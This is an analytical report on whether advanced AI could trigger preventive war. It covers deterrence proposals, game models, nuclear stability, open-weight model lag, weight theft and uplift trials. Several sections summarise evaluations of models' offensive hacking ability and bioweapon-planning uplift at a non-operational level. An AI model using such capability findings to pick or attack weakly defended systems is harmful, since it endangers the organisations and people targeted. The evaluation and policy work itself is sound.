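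The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive earlier in some fields than in others, so no single step would justify starting a war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that deterrence also requires rivals to be able to observe dangerous progress and stop it in time.

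Mazarr also doubts that either superpower could carry out the threat. He argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a country could block the attack if it reached superintelligence before its rival noticed. Both governments would therefore watch for the slightest sign of a breakthrough and might attack by mistake. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by attacking first.

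Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think states will probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. This reasonably answers the charge that MAIM would create a new danger, but MAIM still needs a recognisable threshold and a workable form of attack, which are the weakest parts of the proposal.

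Small, secret acts of sabotage are more plausible than air raids. Mueller points out that defences deter an attacker only if a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker. A government might attempt a cyberattack with a 5 per cent chance of success if it takes few resources and nobody can trace it. A country that is losing the race might also accept retaliation in kind, since its own AI industry is less valuable. But attacks small enough to hide usually do less damage, so they may delay a project without stopping it.

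Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other's progress, avoid falling far behind, and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. According to Clark, so does the RAND study of preventive attack, which recommends spreading AI development across many protected data centres. MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, because a country can only sabotage targets it can reach. The United States would find it hard to leave its AI industry open to attack to reassure China, since private companies own most of it.

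### Game models of the race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with such a game between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the two countries the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Root then adds new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds of play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repetition, which often helps cooperation because players can punish each other later.

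The result changes when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. These dangers can give the rivals a reason to cooperate against proliferation. Widespread access could therefore make war between the two largest powers less likely, if they recognise the shared danger in time to act.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* also starts from this game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too. They reason that a race increases the risks of great-power war, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

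An example with invented numbers shows how the two games differ. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country and winning the race alone is worth 10. A country that expects its rival to hold back will then race. But if the winner has a one-in-four chance of losing control of its AI, an outcome worth −10, winning is worth only 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, so each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. Inspections could help a lot in this second game, because each government mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so neither model can predict what the two governments will do. But the models do show that beliefs about loss of control affect the chance of war as well as that of an accident.

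*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers for a country that races: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The paper describes several ways the race could cause a war. Governments might let AI make more military decisions, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe they would win. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. These are failures of information, Fearon's other explanation for war, and they can occur without any real shift in power.

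Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not destroy the rival's programme, and the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless. But they think one might take the risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A race could also aggravate the dispute over Taiwan, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

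### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

If AI let one country destroy another's nuclear forces in a single attack, the attacker would no longer face the enormous damage from war that keeps the two at peace. Fearon considers this unlikely in his chapter of the 2025 collection. He defines AGI broadly, including superintelligence, so that his argument does not depend on one forecast of progress.

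Fearon begins with the fact that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion by much larger powers. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger one. Even a country made vastly richer by AGI would still face a rival able to destroy some of its cities.

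The country could escape this only with a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. For example, if a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would succeed in only about 37 per cent of attempts. Fearon does not see how AGI could even estimate the chance of success reliably. The target country could also add decoys, move its forces at random, or hide weapons in the sea or in the attacker's own country.

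A cyberattack might disable the defender's communications, but only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could disconnect more of its systems from outside networks and send orders with paper codebooks. Missile defence has similar problems, because it has to deal with decoys and with weapons that change course unpredictably. An enemy that could not get its missiles through might smuggle in small bombs, perhaps along existing drug-smuggling routes. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that even if AGI found the best possible war plan, carrying it out would still be a gamble.

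Fearon admits that an AI that could control the minds of generals or leaders would defeat most of these countermeasures, though nuclear war would then be only one of many problems. He also accepts that AGI could improve a first strike's chance of success until the other side adapted. His case is weaker here, because a country may need years to build new submarines while its rival can install new software overnight. Fearon thinks a planned attack would still be unlikely during that period. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

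Other analysts think AI might expose forces that are now hard to find. Submarines survive because the sea is large and noisy, and mobile launchers survive because they can move before anyone acts on a satellite photograph. An AI that combined data from many sensors might find and track them continuously. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a policy researcher at RAND, who argues that perhaps no computer could combine the necessary data well enough, particularly against an enemy that uses decoys. Rendall and colleagues respond to Fearon's general scepticism by saying that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that people trying to imagine what a superintelligence could do to nuclear forces might be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans could defeat them.

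This objection weakens any claim that a disarming strike is impossible. It gives less reason to expect one, because leaders would have to risk their cities on an AI's untested forecast. They would struggle to check even a correct forecast.

Leaders could still start a war because they believed their enemy was capable of such a strike. Kreps and colleagues include a warning from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, that a state might feel compelled to attack first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* likewise treats a credible expectation of an imminent AGI takeover as a danger in itself. Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified fears could make states quick to fire in a crisis. By contrast, Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great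 deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, including the idea of windows for disarming strikes. Governments that share this scepticism have less reason to panic.

Nuclear deterrence also protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally with them. Fearon expects AGI to help countries take or defend territory against opponents without that protection, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that better sensors and weapons would favour defenders on balance, since attackers have to cross open ground. Each side would worry that the other had sabotaged its computers, which could make both more reluctant to begin a complicated operation. But if only one side could find and exploit flaws in the other's computers, it might briefly have an opportunity to attack.

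### What changes when many groups have the technology

A preventive strike on AI works best when there is only one target. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each copy of a model, independently of the others. The chance of destroying every copy falls to about 35 per cent if there are ten and about 0.5 per cent if there are fifty. On average, five of the fifty would survive, and any one of them could be copied to replace the rest. The attacker would also have to know where all fifty were, which is difficult because a copy can be kept on a disk in a drawer.

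The attacker could target chips and power supplies instead, since large models need a lot of computing power. This would work better against a company running a million AI agents than against a group that needs only one copy of a model for advice. It would also become less effective as people learned to run capable models on cheaper hardware, which Rendall and colleagues expect in the long run.

A government that fears widespread AI therefore has a reason to attack early, before copies spread. If it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a single copy, and expects one copy to become ten within a year, waiting cuts its chance of destroying them all to 35 per cent. This resembles the commitment problem, except that the pressure to attack comes from having fewer targets worth striking as time passes. The pressure would be strongest before a leading developer released a model or lost it to thieves.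 This fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement that preserving a monopoly is the likelier motive for attack, a motive that disappears once thousands of groups have the model.

The government would still have to choose the right target. If five developers were close to releasing similar models, destroying one would achieve little, and several might be in nuclear-armed countries. A weak state might have the most to fear from the release but no way to attack the developer. A great power could attack a small developer in a non-nuclear country much more easily, but it could probably also stop the release by threatening sanctions or buying the company. An attack is usually among the most expensive ways to use the time before a model spreads.

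After the model has spread, deterrence by threat of retaliation becomes harder because victims may not know who attacked them. Mueller sees this problem in attacks by states too, since an attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment. With thousands of possible culprits, a government might retaliate against the wrong one. If criminals disabled a power grid during a border crisis, the victim might blame its neighbour. Cold War strategists called a war set off by a third party a catalytic war. Better tools for tracing attacks would reduce this danger, and Mueller considers them desirable for any strategy.

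Many armed groups also have no cities or industry to threaten. A government can still threaten their leaders, money and families, or the state that shelters them, but not with the kind of loss that deters North Korea. A person who wants to die in an attack is even harder to deter. Governments are therefore more willing to attack such groups early, and a militia without weapons of mass destruction can retaliate much less than a nuclear power can. Most of these attacks are police raids or limited air strikes. An attack becomes a first strike between states mainly when the group is in another country whose government objects and fights back.

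Bargaining with many groups is also difficult, because a deal with one does not bind the others, and paying one group to stop may attract new ones that also want payment. In civil wars, rebels who give up their weapons must trust the government not to attack them afterwards, which the political scientist Barbara Walter identified in 1997 as a major obstacle to peace agreements. AI makes it harder for the government to trust the rebels as well, because they can hand in rifles in front of observers but cannot prove that they have deleted every copy of a model.

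Fearon considers the spread of such abilities to individuals and groups more dangerous than a great power with superweapons. If AGI let anyone design, make and release a deadly infectious disease, he is sure that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Governments have reasons to avoid such weapons that groups may lack, including fear of retaliation and the risk of infecting their own people. Producing and delivering large quantities of a chemical or biological agent has so far been difficult and has given police a chance to notice. An agent that spread by itself would remove much of that obstacle, although Fearon does not claim that AGI will certainly make one easy to design.

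He also fears what he calls mass subversion, in which governments, groups and individuals use AI to run more effective propaganda campaigns. He thinks many competing campaigns would probably leave people unable to trust anyone, which would make it harder for a government to organise a vaccination programme or raise taxes. Fearon thinks social media has already had some of this effect without much help from AI. He doubts that anyone could make a whole population believe the same thing.

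Fearon proposes cooperative remedies. The United States and China share an interest in keeping mass-casualty weapons away from terrorists, just as the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Controls would be harder to enforce in biology, because the same research produces medicines and is difficult to monitor. Limits on propaganda would be harder still to agree on, because many states use it. Fearon's chapter supports the fear that widespread AI will help dangerous groups, but he does not argue that governments will respond by attacking one another.

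Leaders of weak governments often fear coups and rebellions more than invasion, and the political scientist Steven David argued in 1991 that they choose foreign allies partly for protection against enemies at home. If such a government expected AI to reduce its chance of beating a rebel movement from 0.7 to 0.3, cracking down now would be the better choice in the two-period example. The government might arrest opposition leaders, bomb rebel villages or cut off the internet in a restless province. These measures could drive more people to join the rebels and bring about the decline the government feared.

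A regime in this position would have few soldiers to spare for a foreign war, because it would need its best troops near the capital. It might still raid rebel camps across a border or accuse a neighbour of arming the rebels, and either could lead to a regional war. A disarming strike on another state's nuclear forces or data centres would be far beyond its capabilities. The main exception is a nuclear-armed state that begins to lose control of its territory. Other powers might then attack to seize or destroy its weapons before an armed group could take them.

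## Measurements: how fast advanced AI spreads by release, copying and theft

A government that wants to act before an AI capability spreads has as long as it takes others to match, copy or steal the best model. Open release gives the clearest measure of that time, because anyone can test an open-weight model when it appears and compare it with older closed ones. Most estimates from 2026 say open-weight models match the best closed models three to nine months later, depending on what the tests cover and how the testers calculate the delay.

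### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a broader estimate in May using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

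That figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with an older closed one. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's main score to be higher, the average delay rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The stricter rule therefore puts it at least five months behind, but the generous rule could treat it as equal to Gemini 3 Pro because their margins of error overlap a great deal.

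In the same data, the best closed model was 8 points ahead on an average day. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

The best evidence on hacking comes from governments. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The second was a set of simulated computer networks that a model had to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model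 released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured delays of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Different testers can reach very different estimates of how far behind a model is. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on AISI's short tasks. On the company network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best even when new. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on its own tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a delay of six to seven months for hacking. In September, it gave about seven months on a test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

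| Published | Evaluator | What was compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, early 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
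| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 3 and 6 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend, because the methods differ. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the delay for Chinese models could grow to nine months as they lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. The article uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. This gap is hard to reconcile with a delay of 93 days for the same Kimi model. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index, which pushed Chinese models slightly further down.

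### Why a delay in months can mislead

AI is improving faster than it used to. Epoch's top score rose by about 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering, and has risen by 14 a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A group that stays six months behind the best models therefore trails them by about 7 points now, compared with about 3 under the old trend.

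Most estimates also describe past delays. For example, *How far behind are open models?* reports that DeepSeek's R1 matched the result of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on one test 4.3 months later. That delay is easy to measure, but it could be assigned to either the month o1-preview came out or the month R1 caught up. A hospital's security team wants to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that until it happens.

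The first model to pass a given score may also have been a little lucky. If evaluators test twenty closed models and five open ones, the closed group has more chances of an early lucky pass, which makes the measured delay too long. Other errors shorten it. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, probably because open models' developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so outsiders can't test them and the comparison omits them.

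The choice of tests can create or hide a trend. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of benchmarks for models of every period. If nearly all recent models get full marks on an old test, open models will seem to have caught up even if they are still far behind on harder work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models have useful qualities that benchmarks miss, and are more reliable than open models with similar scores.

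A general score is a particularly poor guide to dangerous ability. A model could be four months behind on average, six months behind in hacking and a year behind in biology. AISI warns that its hacking results can't be used to judge ability in other fields. Some kinds of harm also require a long series of steps, and a model that usually fails at the last step may still score fairly well on average.

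### Kimi K3

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), reported that K3 immediately beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading American models, in a test of building website interfaces. American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

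In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI made the smaller claim that K3 still trailed those two models overall but beat the others tested. Moonshot also reported that K3 worked alone for 48 hours and designed a small computer chip, which it tested in simulation. In another example, K3 took about two hours to reproduce astrophysics results that Moonshot thinks would take an experienced researcher one or two weeks. Companies choose such examples to show their products at their best. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that K3's benchmark results overstated its ability and guessed that it was about six months behind.

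A week after the launch, CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with AISI, which found that K3 was far behind the strongest models at hacking. In one test, models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most serious result is full control, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws, and K3 never did. On AISI's 32-step company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

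Safeguards on rival models may explain part of the difference between K3's rankings and these results. In one of Moonshot's coding tests, Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35 per cent of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. CAISI and AISI turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another explanation: K3 learned partly from other models' answers. If those models refuse to write attacks, K3 would have had few examples of attacks to learn from.

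K3 is dangerous in hacking even though it is behind the most capable models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts on the simulated company network, while the most capable models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody has given it a way in. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That estimate is very rough because it is based on one success in ten attempts. A real company would also have alarms and staff who might respond to the first failure, which the simulated network lacked.

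K3 is easy to store but expensive to run. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the American chipmaker AMD (2026), and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Most of the model is divided into 896 sections, called experts, and K3 uses only 16 of them at a time. It therefore needs only about 103 billion weights to produce each word or part of a word. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next word may need a different 16 experts, so all of them have to stay in the chips' fast memory.

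AMD ran K3 on a server with eight of its large data-centre chips. The model and its working notes for a very long text would fill about 71 per cent of the chips' memory. AMD checked only that the answers were correct and made no claim about speed. Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked chips to run K3 efficiently. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so even the eight-chip server probably costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Hobbyists have suggested linking 16 small desktop machines for about $100,000, though this would be slower.

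### The falling price of running a model

Most users can pay a hosting company for each task instead of buying a server. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI how quickly that price is falling. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. It fell by about 47 per cent every quarter, or 13-fold a year.

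If that rate held, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost $769 after one year ($10,000 ÷ 13) and $59 after two. Almost anyone could then afford to attempt an attack that only a well-funded group could afford before, provided that the cost of AI was what had held others back.

Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. They fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and about 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the $10,000 task needed an ability that was already two years old, it would still cost about $2,100 after one year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower average of 5- to 10-fold a year, at which the task would cost between $100 and $400 after two years.

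These figures all come from exam questions and puzzles. One reader of Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that a real project also involves failed attempts, checking and human work, whose costs fall more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, noted that AI companies are making large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. The cheapest provider may also be a closed service that bans users it catches planning an attack. A criminal would then have to pay a less careful provider's price.

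Open models can also be very cheap, and the price of AI is already a minor obstacle for some hacking tasks. AISI calculated that, at developers' advertised rates, a long attempt on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

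The 13-fold fall applies to running models of a fixed ability, not to training new ones. Epoch finds that the cost of training a leading model is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if one of today's leading models cost $100 million to train, its counterpart in two years would cost about $1.2 billion. The cost of running the newest models is also rising, by 3- to 18-fold a year according to *The Price of Progress*.

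Catching up takes much less computation than leading. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4, a closed model that Elon Musk's company xAI released six months earlier, got nearly the same score on Epoch's index but took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is off by a lot, K2.5 would still have used far less computation.

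Renting the chips to train K2.5 would cost roughly $8 million, assuming each data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training would take about 4 million chip-hours. The estimate excludes staff, data and the experiments that fail before a successful training run. A rich cartel could pay the rental bill, but it would still have to find a team that knew how to use the chips.

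### Distillation

Developers who are behind can save money through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The most useful answers include the reasoning behind them, which teaches the new model how to solve related problems. The developer still needs chips, engineers and usually a fairly capable model of its own to start from.

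In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

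There is a fairly strong case that distillation is only one factor. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes that model's results mainly to Z.ai's skill, and notes that the company dates from 2019 and the first GLM model from 2021. Moonshot says that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. Distillation would not produce those design changes. But Mowshowitz thought that K3 was closer to the leaders in its later training, where examples from another model are most useful, than in the initial training that gives a model most of its knowledge. One would expect that pattern if K3's developers had relied partly on distillation.

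American companies are now making distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that developers are hiding more of their models' reasoning. At around the same time, the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models for lack of chips. If Chinese models fall further behind, either change could be the cause, so the wider gap would not prove that they depended on distillation.

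Distillation matters less for armed groups than for companies. A militia has little reason to train a general model from another model's answers when it can download one a company has already trained. But it might want a small model that is good at one task and runs on cheap equipment. Training that would take far less computing power than training a general model, but someone would still have to know how to do it.

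### Theft and leaks

Stealing the weights would give the thief the model itself, without delay. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, set out five levels of security against this, matching the five tiers of attacker in the scale that Zhang later used. A company at a given level should be able to stop attackers in the matching tier and every tier below it.

| Level | Attackers a company should be able to stop |
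|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets, with up to about $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees, with up to about $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, with up to about $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to about $1 billion |

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that protection against the most capable states would take years of further work. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger security for its model Claude Opus 4. The security was designed to stop most criminal gangs and other non-state thieves, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The measures included limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems, which protect larger files better. If other companies have reached a similar standard, a cartel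 would struggle to steal a leading model, but China or Russia might succeed. However, a company's description of its own security is weak evidence, because the company has no reason to publish its weaknesses and may not know about all of them.

Some early leaks did not require a skilled attacker. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older Mistral model. In both cases the weights had already left the developer's own systems. Neither model was among the most capable of its time, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well companies protect their best models.

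Successful thefts may stay secret for years. In 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. OpenAI had not told the public. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. A spy agency that stole a model's weights would also have good reason to keep the theft secret, because the company might improve its defences if it found out.

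A stolen model might not spread far. A state that secretly stole its rival's best model would lose its advantage by giving copies to everyone. A gang selling the weights would also want to limit copies, but each buyer could make more. Theft leads to the kind of spread described in RAND's Wild Frontier only if somebody publishes or resells the model. Open release reaches far more people, and because it lags by only a few months, most of them have little need to steal a model.

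### What different groups can do with a copy

Anyone who obtains a copy of a model still needs chips to run it at scale. According to Epoch, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, a common data-centre chip made by Nvidia. That is enough for about 23,000 groups of 64 chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in China has only about 7 per cent as much computing power, and a cartel with a single server has almost none. Even Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A shortage of chips matters most to a group that wants thousands of AI agents to attack different targets at once, or to a defender that wants to check every piece of software a country uses.

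A copy also comes without the engineers who know how to use it. Moonshot warns that K3's answers can become very unstable if the surrounding software does not feed its earlier reasoning back to it correctly. It also admits that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions when its instructions are unclear. An experienced team can work around both problems, but a small group might not realise why its agent keeps failing.

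A copy also does not improve by itself. Someone who downloaded K3 in July still had K3 when its successor came out. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro as well, but it did not have to. Only a few companies supply strong open models, and Interconnects expects the Chinese ones to have trouble raising money. If the companies supplying these models stopped releasing weights, existing copies would fall steadily further behind newer models.

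These limits affect groups very differently. A rich state can buy the newest closed models, run open ones in its own data centres, and perhaps steal what it cannot buy. It can also order companies on its territory to give it access to unreleased models. A poor state can do much less of this.

A large company can also buy the newest models, and it has the engineers to adapt open ones. It probably gains more from cheap AI than any other non-state actor. But it has an address, bank accounts and managers whom a court can punish, so it has strong reasons to avoid illegal uses.

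A cartel can afford its own server, which it could use without any outside company watching. For a few hundred thousand dollars, it could have a model about three to seven months behind the best ones. Its main difficulty would probably be finding people who can run the model and use its answers.

Someone with an ordinary income can pay a hosting company to use K3 but cannot afford the equipment to run it privately. Models that fit on a home computer are weaker. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. A lone attacker who wants to avoid any company's monitoring therefore has to wait longer for a given level of capability, and may get a model that is less reliable than one would expect from its scores.

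RAND's Wild Frontier assumes that developing and deploying AGI are "cheap and easy". Evidence on deployment supports much of this assumption. People can download models that are a few months behind the best, and the price of using a given level of ability is falling quickly. If developers built AGI and continued to publish models at the present rate, many companies and criminal groups could run something similar within a year, though far fewer could run it on a large scale.

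Leading models cost more to train every year, and the cheaper ones come from established companies with years of experience. These measurements give no evidence that a militia could train a leading model, let alone the superintelligence that less cautious groups build in RAND's scenario. The spread of AI to such groups depends on what a few companies publish, so it could slow sharply if those companies or their governments decided to stop publication.

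## Experiments: what AI models add to an attacker's abilities

A downloaded model makes an armed group more dangerous only if it lets the group's members do something they could not do before. Researchers test this with uplift studies, in which they randomly assign volunteers to do the same task with or without AI, then score the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined than those who don't. The comparison group keeps ordinary internet access, since any attacker already has search engines, online textbooks and instructional videos. In the best studies, the assessors do not know who had AI.

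If 50 per cent of the AI group and 25 per cent of the internet group finish a task, the uplift is 25 percentage points, or a factor of two. A rise from one success in 1,000 to two in 1,000 is also a factor of two, so a large factor can describe a very small change. AI can also make people worse at a task by giving them confident but wrong advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies that people improve.

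*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial, published in November, in which the developer of a model called Beam compared it with Kimi K3 instead of the internet. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using only the model assigned to them. Anyone can already download K3, so this comparison tests how much a new model adds to the existing danger. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to give a statistically significant result.

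### Plans and questions on a screen

The first trials found little benefit from AI. In 2024, RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between RAND's groups, meaning that if AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. Also in 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested were much weaker than those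 anyone can download today.

Anthropic later ran trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports that participants with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 2.53 times as high as those without Claude, and that participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), from the Brazilian news site Último Segundo, participants with Claude also made fewer of the mistakes that experts considered important. But trials of this type had only about eight to ten participants, so one or two unusually able people could have changed the result substantially.

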